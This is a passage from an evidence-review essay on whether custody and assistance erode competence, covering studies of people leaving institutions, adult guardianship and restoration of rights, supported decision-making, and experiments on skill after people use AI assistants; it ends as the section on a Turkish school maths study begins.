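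The studies that followed only movers had more varied results. Of 19 in the United States, 13 found a significant improvement in everyday abilities, but two found a significant decline. One decline was measured six months after the move, and the same people improved significantly over the next year and a half. The other decline, among 157 people in Wyoming, was still present after six years. A small New Zealand study also found a decline. Problem behaviour, such as aggression, improved in some places and got worse in others.

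These studies probably make leaving look somewhat better than it was. Kim and colleagues warn that people who did badly and returned to an institution were usually missing from the results. Suppose 90 of 100 movers each gain five points, while the other ten each lose 20 and go back. A study that counts only those still in the community will report an average gain of five points, but the average for all 100 is two and a half. According to the National Elf Service's *Meta analysis of deinstitutionalisation finds moderate gains*, an analysis of 23 studies found moderate improvements in three-quarters of the skill areas, but research design significantly predicted the size of the improvements.

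*Longitudinal changes in adaptive behaviors of movers and stayers* (2005) provides some of the best evidence that staying in an institution does harm. It matched 150 people who moved out with 150 who stayed, and assessed them up to 27 months after the moves. The movers gained independence and household skills, while the stayers lost social and cognitive skills. The study comes close to comparing similar people with more and less protection. But the stayers may also have lost friends and familiar staff as others moved out, so the closure programme itself could have caused part of their decline.

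*Longitudinal study on the adaptive and challenging behaviors of deinstitutionalized adults* (2002) reported less encouraging results from Minnesota, where most of the 148 movers had severe or profound disabilities and had spent decades in institutions. Everyday abilities declined in those who moved to intermediate care facilities, a federally regulated type of home, and did not change in those supported by a separate programme of home and community services, so moving to a smaller building is evidently not enough by itself. A more recent British review, *A Systematic Review of Outcomes for People With Intellectual Disabilities*, found general improvement in most studies, though in several of them some people did no better or got worse after moving.

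### Long-stay psychiatric patients in London

In 1985 the Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) began to study the closure of two large London psychiatric hospitals, Friern and Claybury. *The TAPS Project* (Leff, Trieman and colleagues, 2000) summarises what happened to 670 patients who had spent more than a year in hospital and didn't have dementia. Nearly 80 per cent moved to staffed houses, which had an average of eight residents each. Each house had about ten rules, compared with 26 on the hospital wards.

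Five years later, the patients' psychiatric symptoms and problem behaviour were about the same as before. They had become better at using public transport and other facilities. Their domestic skills improved in the first year, but they lost some of these gains over the next four. Most still led impoverished social lives, though 84 per cent wanted to stay where they were. *Factors Associated with Length of Stay in Psychiatric Inpatient Services in London* notes that the team followed up only 53 per cent of the sample at five years, so these results are incomplete.

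People could have lost domestic skills again because staff in the new homes gradually took over the cooking. Ageing could also explain the loss, and more of them had trouble walking by the end. Gains also faded in *Better off in the community*, where former patients looked after themselves better after one year but not after five. Their domestic skills never improved. Donnelly, McGilloway and colleagues (1996), in *Leaving hospital*, found little change of any kind among 188 people who left six hospitals in Northern Ireland.

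Some evidence suggests that withdrawal can lessen. Leff, Thornicroft and colleagues followed 114 of the London patients and found that their negative symptoms, such as flat emotion and social withdrawal, improved between the first and fifth years after discharge. Wing and Brown had connected much the same symptoms with poor surroundings. But the hospitals discharged their most able patients first, and negative symptoms did not improve in the full group of 670. Either the early leavers had more potential to recover, or something about their new homes suited them better.

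### Whether illness explains the deficits

A 1985 study by the psychiatrist Eve Johnstone and her colleagues compared patients who had stayed in hospital with patients who had been discharged. Johnstone, Owens and Leary, in *VI. Comparison of the 1975—85 Cohort with the 1970—75 Cohort*, describe it as an investigation of how much institutionalisation contributes to the disabilities of schizophrenia. If hospital life makes people apathetic, those who have left should be in a clearly better state. If they have much the same deficits as those who stayed, the illness is a more likely cause.

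Doctors tend to discharge the patients who are doing best, so discharged patients should look better than those who stay, even if the hospital has done no harm. Finding that they do better is therefore only weak evidence against hospitals. If they do no better despite this selection, that is fairly strong evidence that custody isn't keeping patients ill.

The TAPS team reduced this problem by matching 494 discharged patients with similar patients who were likely to stay for another year, as described in *Quality of life of long-stay patients discharged from two psychiatric institutions*. *Outcomes for Long-Term Patients One Year After Discharge From a Psychiatric Hospital* reports few clinical or social differences after a year between patients who left and those who stayed. This counts against the idea that hospital routine was suppressing a large amount of ability that would return once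 patients left.

The comparison is weaker evidence against permanent harm. Both groups had already spent at least a year in hospital, and often much longer, so both would have any damage from those years. A year out of hospital may also be too short for people to relearn what they have lost. If the damage is permanent or takes years to undo, other evidence would be needed to blame the hospital for it. The simplest reading is that schizophrenia itself causes most of the lasting symptoms, while everyday skills depend more on where people live.

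Better evidence is scarce. Dalton-Locke and colleagues (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Mental Health Rehabilitation Services*, found 18 studies of closure programmes, only one of which randomly assigned patients to a group home or continued hospital care. Most patients remained stable after leaving, and several studies reported better social functioning, but the studies were generally of low quality.

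### Closures without adequate services

When Pennhurst and the London hospitals closed, new homes were ready and researchers were studying the moves. Conroy and Bradley thought that many American states had failed by comparison when they discharged psychiatric patients. Hospitals had often released people with a supply of medication but nowhere to live, no support and nothing to do all day. Conroy and Bradley believed that most of the homeless people whom politicians worried about had come out of psychiatric hospitals, but gave no figures. A person left homeless in this way might well look incompetent, but that would be poor evidence that he couldn't run a household.

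In London, where services were much better, Leff and colleagues estimated that only four patients (0.6 per cent) became homeless in five years. Three of the four had been homeless before they entered hospital. This is good evidence that closing a hospital needn't make its patients homeless, but it doesn't apply to places that discharged people without keeping track of them, where homelessness was probably most common.

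There is even less evidence about prison. Eighteen of the London patients committed 24 recorded criminal incidents over the five years, and three who had assaulted members of the public went to prison. This doesn't suggest that large numbers of former long-stay patients went to prison, at least when they had staffed homes. But closing a hospital can also affect people who become ill later and can't get a bed. A study of former patients doesn't include these people, so it can't show how many of them end up in prison.

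Friern's closure led to a shortage of hospital beds. The plans had cut the number of beds for new admissions, and doctors on duty increasingly saw patients who they thought needed a bed when none was free. Planners had also overlooked how often former long-stay patients would need to return, and about 38 per cent of them went back into hospital during the five years. The local service had to reverse the cuts.

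Leff and colleagues found no increase in deaths or suicides after discharge. By mid-1984, 77 of the original Pennhurst residents had died there and 15 had died in their new homes, but these figures can't be compared directly because many people spent most of the period at Pennhurst. Researchers were still arguing in 1998 about whether moving raises the risk of death for people with intellectual disabilities, and published a series of papers that year disputing data from California. The studies of skills can't settle the question because people who die after a move aren't included in the final average.

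### How much support recovery took

The most convincing recoveries were in the everyday skills of adults with intellectual disabilities, including people with severe disabilities who had spent decades in an institution. Psychiatric patients also regained some practical skills, but less reliably. Neither group recovered simply because people stopped helping them. Those who left Pennhurst received 225 hours of training, therapy and organised activity a month, compared with 189 for those who stayed.

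But they received fewer of these hours at home and more at day programmes. Among the movers, the total number of hours had almost no relation to how much they improved. Perhaps much of the useful practice was too ordinary for anyone to count, such as carrying a plate to a sink a few steps away. If so, these people needed staff who were nearby but left them something to do.

Preparation before a move may also help. When a psychiatric hospital in Como, Italy, closed, some of its 149 patients had six months of intensive rehabilitation before discharge and the others had routine care. Mastroeni, Bellotti and colleagues (2005) report in *Clinical and Social Outcomes five years after closing a mental hospital* that the rehabilitation group was significantly less disabled throughout the next five years. The assessors didn't know who had received which treatment, so this result is more credible than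 most.

Trieman and Leff (2002), in *Long-term outcome of long-stay psychiatric in-patients*, followed 72 patients whom Friern's staff considered too disturbed for ordinary homes. They moved into four special units, which had between 1 and 1.7 nurses per patient. Their care cost an average of £1,158 a week, compared with £664 for the whole London sample. After a year, their everyday skills had hardly changed. After five years, the 61 survivors were better at housework, looking after themselves and getting about the community, even though their delusions and hallucinations had not improved and their negative symptoms were worse. The proportion who were physically aggressive had fallen from 47 to 7 per cent.

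Trieman and Leff credit rehabilitation, but one of the four units offered very little of it, and the proportion of patients who moved on did not differ significantly between the units. Time or a less restrictive life may therefore have helped as much as the programme did, although each unit had so few patients that a real difference could easily have been missed. The study also had no comparison group that stayed in an ordinary hospital ward.

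By the end of the five years, 29 of the 72 had moved to homes in the community. Friern's staff may have been right in 1993 that none of them could manage there. If the hospital had stayed open, staff could have kept all 29 in custody because of that judgement, and nobody would have discovered that it was no longer true.

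## Court records and surveys of adults under guardianship

A court can take away an adult's right to make her own decisions without moving her into an institution. A woman under guardianship may still live in her own flat and cook her own dinner, while somebody else has the right to decide where she lives, what treatment she has and how she spends her money. The fourth link of the loop is easier to see here than in a care home, because a judge must cite the ward's incapacity as the reason for the order.

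### How a court appoints a guardian

Guardianship rules vary by US state, but *Beyond Guardianship* (2018), a report by the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, describes the usual sequence. Someone who knows the person well, often a parent, an adult child or a social worker, files a petition claiming that the person can't make their own decisions and needs a guardian. The court notifies the person's relatives, usually appoints a lawyer for the person, and gets an expert's evaluation. At the hearing, the judge generally has to find that the person has a disabling condition that makes them unable to manage their personal or financial affairs. In many cases the judge needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than "more likely than not".

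A judge can easily mistake what a person does for what he is able to do. A man with a drawer full of unpaid bills may have dementia and no longer understand them, but he may instead be depressed, or his wife may have paid every bill until she died. A diagnosis of early dementia doesn't establish which explanation is right, since many people with early dementia pay their bills.

Hearings often leave little time for such questions. A court committee in Utah complained that judges removed people's right to decide with the "procedural rigor of processing a traffic ticket". Local reporters found that hearings there lasted seconds on average when the paperwork was in order. A 1994 study of ten states found that only about a third of the people facing guardianship had a lawyer at the hearing, and that courts granted 94 per cent of petitions.

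A high success rate doesn't prove that judges were careless, because a petition typically costs between $1,500 and $5,000, and few families would pay that for a relative who was managing well. Some courts also refuse more often. Researchers who read 2,414 New York case files from 2002 to 2012 found that the court had appointed a guardian in 68 per cent of them. The study excluded cases under New York's separate, easier procedure for people with intellectual disabilities.

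### How broad the orders are

A plenary order transfers nearly all of an adult's decisions to the guardian, and a limited order transfers only the ones it names. If a woman understands what her doctor tells her but forgets to pay the rent, a limited order could give a guardian control of her money and leave her in charge of her medical care. Many state laws tell judges to prefer limited orders. The literature review for the National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship* collects figures on what judges actually do:

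| Group studied | Date of study or data | Breadth of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Guardianship cases in ten US states | 1994 | 87% plenary |
| People with intellectual disabilities in Michigan | 2002 | More than 54% plenary |
| Public guardianship cases, in which the state provides the guardian | 2007 | 10% limited |
| Adults with developmental disabilities in participating states | 2014–15 | 42% had full guardianship, 7% limited |

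The last row includes people without a guardian. Among those who had one, six in seven were under full guardianship, which is close to the 1994 figure despite two decades of reform. *Understanding the Gap* also concludes that most orders impose full guardianship, although the laws of most states favour orders tailored to the person.

These figures don't show how many orders are too broad. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to make any of the decisions that a plenary order transfers to a guardian. To count the orders that are too broad, researchers would have to compare each one with an independent assessment of what the ward could still decide.

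Judges have reasons to write broad orders for people who don't need them yet. According to the National Council on Disability, they may want to err on the side of protection, struggle to identify exactly which decisions a person can't make, or wish to avoid another hearing when a disease gets worse. Avoiding a second hearing can save the ward money, because her estate may have to pay for her lawyer, the guardian's lawyer and a new evaluation. But a woman with early Alzheimer's then loses the right to make some decisions now because she will probably be unable to make them in three years, and by then lack of practice may have added to the effects of the disease.

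Many young wards have had no chance to practise as adults. In a study of 221 guardianship files from Michigan, more than half of the people were 18 when someone filed the petition, and over 90 per cent were still in public school. In a Texas sample of 165 cases filed in 2013, 51 per cent concerned someone turning 18. Schools often suggest guardianship to parents, and staff at one school for children with developmental disabilities, which researchers visited in 2008, recommended it to every family. These young people may never have had a bank account, let alone failed to manage one. Like the young children in Bucharest, they are at more risk of not learning skills in custody than of losing skills they already have.

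### How an order could reduce competence

The simplest argument is that wards get less practice making decisions once a guardian signs the lease, chooses the dentist and handles the banking. According to the National Council on Disability's review, people with intellectual disabilities who have more opportunities to make decisions tend to be more self-determined and better at deciding, for example about money. But this association could also arise because families give more choices to people who already choose well.

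The legal scholar Bruce Winick (1995), in *The Side Effects of Incompetency Labeling*, connected a finding of incompetence with low self-esteem, passivity and feelings of inadequacy. Somebody who believes the finding has less reason to try, so he gets less practice and may do worse the next time anyone tests him. Langer and Benevento's experiment with subordinate labels is consistent with this, and a court's label lasts much longer than theirs and brings a real loss of power. A court's label should do most harm to wards who understand the ruling, who are probably the more capable ones, since a man with severe dementia may not know that he has a guardian.

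The evidence from wards is thinner than the National Council on Disability's wording suggests. In its review, the Council says "studies have found" that losing the right to decide is likely to harm people's functional abilities, health and well-being. It cites six articles, all in journals of law or of law and another field, which appear to be mainly legal argument. For the statement that wards can feel helpless, hopeless and self-critical, it cites *Intrinsic Motivation*, a general psychology book from 1975. The claim that guardianship reduces functioning therefore seems to rest heavily on research about other people, applied to wards by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, but it is limited by the experiments on helplessness and control, which were short and mostly measured performance.

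Other people may also stop consulting the ward. According to the National Council on Disability, people often treat even wards under limited orders as incompetent in every respect. The Michigan researchers found that limited and plenary guardians exercised nearly the same amount of authority in practice. A hospital receptionist who sees that a patient has a guardian will probably just call the guardian without checking whether the order covers medical decisions.

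People First Scotland (2017), an organisation of people with learning disabilities, reports that it has occasionally lost board members to guardianship orders. Their colleagues believed these members could make decisions about both their own lives and the organisation. The group campaigns to replace guardianship and gives no numbers, but if its account is right, the orders ended some of the members' most demanding practice in making decisions.

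### Personal control and self-determination

In a 2000 article on substitute decision-making and personal control, the disability researcher Roger Stancliffe and colleagues warned that guardianship can seriously interfere with self-determination when guardians control matters that wards could decide alone or with help from people close to them. Their warning concerns control, which a person can lose without becoming less competent. If a guardian chooses a man's flatmate, the man immediately has less control over his home, even if he never gets worse at choosing flatmates.

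Because of the selection effect, wards would probably have less personal control than other people even if guardianship didn't reduce it. A fair comparison would have to match the two groups on housing as well as ability, since a group home's rules can restrict someone as much as a guardian does.

The psychologists Michael Wehmeyer and Karrie Shogren have studied self-determination in young people with disabilities, including how it relates to how they fare after school. Advocates often use such research to argue against guardianship, saying it removes the self-determination that helps people find work and live independently. This argument depends on two causal claims. The first is that self-determination improves people's prospects, rather than simply being more common among people with milder disabilities or better-connected parents. The second is that guardianship reduces self-determination.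 A study that controlled perfectly for ability could show that self-determination helps pupils do better at work without showing whether having a guardian made any of them less self-determined.

The National Core Indicators surveys of people who use American disability services compare those with and without guardians. People without a guardian were more likely to have a paid job, live independently, go on dates and have friends other than staff or relatives. The National Council on Disability mentions no adjustment for the severity of people's disabilities, and without one the comparison is nearly useless as evidence that guardianship does harm. Suppose guardianship has no effect on employment, and half of people with mild disabilities have jobs, compared with a tenth of those with severe disabilities. If three-quarters of people without guardians have mild disabilities, compared with a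 quarter of people with guardians, 40 per cent of those without guardians will have jobs but only 20 per cent of those with guardians, and guardianship will appear to halve employment.

### Whether wards are safer or live better

Guardianship is meant to keep people safe, but the National Council on Disability's review found too little data to say whether wards are safer than other people. Many courts can't say how many adults are under guardianship in their area. The best-known national estimate, about 1.3 million active cases, is extrapolated from the few states with fairly reliable records.

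A. Frank Johns, a lawyer who writes about guardianship, reviewed 22 American projects, studies and conferences from 1961 to 1996 and cited no clear finding that guardianship improved wards' lives. The lack of such a finding would be stronger evidence against guardianship if the 22 had not included conferences, which don't measure its benefits.

The rate of abuse is also hard to estimate. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2010 that it had identified hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians over two decades. In the 20 cases it described in detail, guardians had improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. The office warned that these cases were not representative. There is also no good count of the thefts by relatives and swindlers that guardians prevent.

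It is just as uncertain whether guardianship puts people in institutions. Among 15 state public guardianship programmes, the share of wards living in institutions ranged from 37 to 97 per cent, but some scholars think that guardianship delays moves into institutions. *A Financial Case for a Medical-Legal Partnership* describes patients who were too impaired to agree to leave hospital, approve a transfer or apply for the benefits that would pay for one. Most of them couldn't move to a more suitable place until the state appointed a guardian. Many would count this as help, but each of these patients could appear in a survey as a ward living in an institution. The National Council on Disability says that some people in institutions need a public guardian to help them move out.

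*Impact of a collaboration revolving around virtual capacity evaluations* reports on 54 people in Ohio who came to the attention of adult protective services. Among those who got a guardian, five of the nine who accepted community services stayed at home, compared with five of the 18 who did not accept them. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in that direction about one time in six. People who accept a home aide may also be easier to look after at home in other ways. By contrast, the Cleveland trial, in which protective services seemed to increase admissions to institutions, assigned the services at random.

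A more recent French study, *Impact of Legal Protection on Life-Support Interventions and 3-Month Mortality*, compared survival after intensive care in 266 patients under legal protection and 785 others of similar age admitted in the same years between 2015 and 2023. Within three months, 33 per cent of the protected patients and 39 per cent of the others had died. After adjustment for six clinical factors, the odds of death were 18 per cent lower for protected patients, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from 44 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Nine per cent of protected patients received kidney support, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The study is mildly reassuring about the survival of protected patients, but it didn't measure what they could do for themselves.

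The clearest evidence that guardianship can raise competence comes from wards who no longer needed it. A 2015 review of court rulings found that some people, including people with mental illness, asked for their rights back after improving under regular medical treatment while they had a guardian. If the guardian kept the treatment going, guardianship helped to make itself unnecessary, the reverse of a dependency spiral. The New York files also show guardians obtaining home care, meals and benefits for their wards. Neither source can show how often guardians improve people's abilities, or how often the same people would have improved anyway. A study that tested people before an order and again a year or two later, alongside similar people whose families chose another arrangement, would be much more informative than either source.

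### Proving that capacity has returned

Guardianship usually lasts until the ward dies, according to NCLER, a federally funded centre for legal assistance to older people. Every American state lets a ward ask a court to restore her rights, but she may find it hard to prove her case.

*Supported Decision Making in South America* lists three grounds on which authorities have denied people the right to decide: a diagnosis, the results of their past decisions, and poor decision-making skills. Each makes it hard for a ward to show that she has improved. A diagnosis such as Down syndrome will never change. If the ground is bad results, she needs a record of good ones, but the guardian has been making the decisions. Five years of rent paid on time are no evidence in her favour, because the guardian would have paid it on time whether or not she could have. If she then gives $200 to a man at the bus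 stop, that was her own decision, and it goes on her record. Even if everyone involved is trying to be fair, she is blamed for the bad results while the guardian gets credit for the good ones.

The Administration for Community Living, a US federal agency, says that courts assessing a ward's skills typically rely on clinical statements and on what they see and hear of her in court, sometimes with evidence from ordinary witnesses about the help she needs each day. A test can reveal ability that doesn't show in daily life, as it did with Kelman's patients. But a woman who hasn't handled money for eight years may fail questions about a bank statement that she could answer after a month of using an account. A limited order has an advantage here, because a woman who has kept control of even a small budget can bring its records to court.

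Ryan King, a man with an intellectual disability, was 18 when his parents became his guardians. They had been told that he couldn't otherwise receive adult services. He went on to work at a grocery store and made decisions with his parents' help. In 2007 they asked the court to remove them as guardians because he neither needed nor wanted a guardian. The court refused, and ended the guardianship only nearly ten years later, when new lawyers presented expert evidence about his abilities. King's case shows that a guardianship order can stay in force after the guardians themselves no longer think it is needed, though it gives no reason to think that guardianship had made him less competent.

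The case of Margaret "Jenny" Hatch suggests a way around the problem. Hatch has Down syndrome, and in 2012 her parents asked a Virginia court to make them her guardians (Wallin, 2020, *Living in the Gray*). Hatch later wrote to others in her former position that a disability doesn't mean someone needs a guardian, and that "many times they may need just a little help". The National Council on Disability cites her case, *Ross v. Hatch*, together with rulings from New York and Iowa, for the principle that a guardianship may end once a person has enough support, even if she still meets the state's definition of incapacity. This is much easier for a ward to prove, because she only has to show that she and the people helping her can manage, not that her disability has gone.

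### How often courts restore rights

In a 2017 study by the American Bar Association's Commission on Law and Aging and Virginia Tech, only Minnesota, Washington, Illinois and Kentucky could supply data on restorations of rights. They reported 275 in total over three years. These four states have roughly a tenth of the country's population. If they also have a tenth of its 1.3 million guardianships, and if their records were complete, fewer than one ward in a thousand regained any rights in a typical year. Both assumptions are shaky, but even a rate five times higher would be low.

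A low restoration rate is partly to be expected, because many wards have conditions that only get worse. Dementia was the reason for guardianship in 41 per cent of the New York cases, but in only a few of the 275 restorations. The typical person who regained rights was about 40, lived at home and had a mental illness. Restoration counts don't measure how many wards could manage without a guardian but never get the chance to show it, which is what matters for a dependency spiral.

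Wards who get to court seem to have a decent chance of regaining their rights. In North Carolina, about three-quarters of 223 restoration cases between 2010 and 2015 succeeded. Financial Advisor's *Adults under guardianship should have chance to regain rights, ABA says* reports that courts in the four states restored all financial rights nearly 70 per cent of the time, but the data left out refused petitions, so the figure shows only how complete the successful restorations were. The wards who file probably have the best cases, so the average ward would probably succeed less often than those in North Carolina did.

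Guardians strongly influence who files and who wins. In 40 per cent of the successful cases, the guardian had asked for the restoration. The National Council on Disability also reports that 50 per cent of petitions succeeded when the guardian supported them and 33 per cent when the guardian objected. These rates are well below North Carolina's, so they probably come from harder cases. The second rate may be lower because guardians object more often when the ward really is unable to manage. When a guardian objects, the ward's estate may have to pay the guardian's lawyer. After a Colorado court allowed guardians to oppose wards' petitions, the state changed its law to stop them.

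The standard of proof can also favour keeping an order. At least eight states require whoever seeks restoration to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, the same standard the original petitioner often had to meet to prove incapacity. If two people had identical abilities and the evidence about each was evenly balanced, a judge applying this standard would have to keep the one who already had a guardian under guardianship and leave the other alone. The order would continue only because it already existed, without any loss of competence. One argument for caution is that repeatedly ending and restarting a guardianship is expensive and upsetting. But a state could avoid this by setting a waiting period between petitions, as some do, while keeping the burden of proof on those who want the guardianship to continue.

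### Ireland's review of every ward

Ireland has tried to solve the problem of wards who never ask for a review. A law in force since April 2023 requires courts to review the capacity of every adult ward and discharge them all from the old wardship system, originally within three years. Irish Legal News' *Adult wardship system to continue past phase-out deadline* reports that only 250 of the original 2,173 wards had been discharged by November 2025. According to The Irish Times' *Fears over management of €1.7bn fund linked to slow exit from wardship* (2026), 1,602 remained that month. If the two counts are consistent, about 320 people had left wardship in some other way, most of them probably by dying.

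Shortly before the deadline, 1,210 cases were still live, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Capacity Act set ‘impossible’ deadlines*, and the Irish parliament allowed the High Court to extend individual cases until October 2027. Research by the National Disability Authority, an official advisory body, found that the process was slow and costly and that fewer people wanted to take part than expected. The Law Society of Ireland's *Funds and unfamiliarity are key wardship worries* (2026) identifies concern about who would manage wards' money and unease about an unfamiliar system as two of the main obstacles. Long-stay hospital patients were also often reluctant to leave, and a ward whose savings have been safe with the court for twenty years may have equally good reasons to hesitate.

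A court can discharge a ward without finding him capable. Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* explains that the court makes a declaration about each ward, for example that he has capacity or that he has it with somebody's assistance. These declarations could become unusually good evidence, because the courts have to examine every ward, not just those confident enough to file a petition. If, say, a quarter turned out to have capacity, that would show that wardship had lasted too long for many people. But we couldn't tell whether it had made any of the others less capable unless somebody had assessed them equally carefully when they became wards.

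### Supported decision-making

The new Irish system relies partly on supported decision-making, in which a person gets help to understand and choose but keeps the legal right to decide. This depends on a distinction, described in *Legal Capacity for All* (2024), between mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, and legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights. The UN committee that interprets the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that a state may not take away someone's legal capacity on the ground that her decision-making skills are impaired. A country that followed this strictly would break the fourth link of the spiral, because people might still become less competent, but nobody could legally use that as a reason to decide for them. Critics can reasonably ask what happens to a man in a coma, or to one who is giving his savings to a swindler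 and refuses all advice.

According to the American Bar Association, a supporter may gather information, help the person weigh the risks and likely results, tell a bank or doctor what she has decided, and help her carry it out. Texas was the first American state to recognise such arrangements in statute, and *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* reports that nearly 40 states now do so in some form. Use can lag well behind legal recognition. In Ireland, Hayes Solicitors found only 202 of the lightest agreements, in which someone assists with decisions, and 185 in which two people decide jointly.

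Laws on supported decision-making have spread more because of arguments about rights than because of measured results. Massachusetts, Texas and New York had pilot projects by 2018, but the National Council on Disability still listed areas that needed more study in its report that year. Pilots tend to attract people who have devoted relatives and want to take part, so good results in a pilot wouldn't show what would happen to a typical ward. A better test would offer support by lottery to people facing guardianship, then check a year or two later how well they made decisions with and without their supporters.

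Some advocates would object to testing people without their supporters, but the test would still be worth doing because supporters die, move away and fall out with the people they support. *Between the convention and conventional practice* describes a view of autonomy in which people normally make decisions together, so a decision they need help with is no less their own. This view has some merit, since many competent adults leave their taxes to an accountant.

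Supporters can also take over a person's decisions. *Transitioning to long-term care for older adults with intellectual disabilities* describes people who took part in research about their own move into care but didn't see themselves as making the decision, and went along with staff and relatives. A mother who shows her son only two of the five flats he can afford has made most of the decision for him, perhaps without meaning to. This influence is harder to detect than a guardian's, because the son signs the lease himself and no court reviews the choice.

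Support may also create dependence. A woman whose daughter has gone through every bill with her for ten years may be as lost without her daughter as a ward would be without a guardian. But she has had to look at the bills and agree to pay them, and the bank has had to deal with her. Her getting worse at arithmetic doesn't entitle her daughter to take more control. The daughter has to persuade her mother to give it to her or persuade a judge that her mother is incapable.

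## Studies of skill after people rely on AI

The participants in the studies of AI use were programmers, schoolchildren, doctors and paid online volunteers. Some chose to use an AI system and researchers assigned others to use one, but none were wards, and all kept their full right to make their own decisions. The studies therefore test only whether using AI makes people perform worse afterwards without it. They can't show whether a guardian would treat worse performance as a reason for more control.

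Unlike most research on custody, several of the AI studies included a proper withdrawal test, with a comparison group that had never had the help. Dementia and other progressive illnesses are also unlikely to explain the results, though they often could in the nursing home studies.

Someone can do badly after losing an AI assistant without having lost a skill. A programmer who fails to fix an error may have forgotten how, or may never have learned because the AI always did it for him. Or he may know how but give up after a minute because he is used to faster answers. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a low test score doesn't show which one he has.

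### Fractions and reading questions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems online. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, while a control group worked alone throughout. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers cost them money.

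The second experiment repeated this with more people and a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows the results for the last three problems, after people lost access to the AI. The last column shows the gap between the groups' scores in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| Task | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Gap in solving |
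|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. After all exclusions, the control group had lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of its 191, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test they took beforehand without help. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, which is more believable.

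These experiments almost certainly didn't measure the loss of a skill, because adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Part of the gap may come from missed practice. The control group had just worked through up to a dozen problems and seen the correct solution whenever they got one wrong, while many people in the AI group had mostly copied answers. The other obvious explanation is reduced effort, and skipping is fairly direct evidence of it. But skipping doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the first experiment the AI group solved about 71 per cent of the problems they attempted and the control group solved 83 per cent. In the second experiment the figures were 79 and 83 per cent, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

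Some people may simply have been annoyed at losing the AI. The control group also lost a sidebar in the second and third experiments, but theirs held only old solutions or general advice on taking tests, which few people would miss. The residents in Schulz's experiment may have reacted similarly when their student visitors stopped coming.

In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group's 77 per cent. People who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89 per cent, well above the control group. Using the AI can't explain their higher score, so they were probably better or keener to begin with, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the three easy questions at the start. The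 same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so their result doesn't show that hints are harmless.

These results resemble Avorn and Langer's jigsaw experiment, in which nursing home residents got worse at a puzzle after people helped them with it. The AI experiments had far more participants, which makes it more credible that a short period of help can lower performance. They don't show how long the effect lasts, because participants were tested immediately afterward. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, which makes people want more help. This cycle would not require a guardian, but a single session of about 15 minutes is too short to test whether it occurs.

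### Learning to program

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning to use Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to work on two programming tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

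The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the group without AI, out of a possible 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17 per cent, though 4.15 is closer to 15 per cent of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the chatbot. However, everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

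None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so the experiment measured a failure to acquire the skill, not a loss of it. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. A helper who prevents every mistake may therefore keep people from learning how to recover from mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

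| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

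The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones probably both asked more questions and learned more. Still, the two highest scorers let the chatbot write their code, much as four of the low scorers did. If a larger experiment with random assignment found the same thing, it would suggest that people can learn from work done for them, provided they then make an effort to understand it. A nursing home resident gets no such benefit from watching an assistant button her blouse, because she already understands buttons and needs to keep her fingers in practice.

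The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much either group would remember a month later. An hour is also very little time to learn a new tool. A programmer who used Trio every day with AI might catch up after a few weeks, or might never need to understand it. Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools that write code without waiting for questions to harm learning more, but they did not test any.

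They also found it hard to keep AI away from people who are used to it. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another pilot, after stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Such cheating makes a withdrawal test less sensitive, because some of the people who seem to manage without AI are using it.

### School mathematics in Turkey

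In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a larger experiment on learning, involving nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. It ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered roughly 15 per cent of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The sessions reviewed material the pupils had already met in class, according to the researchers' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

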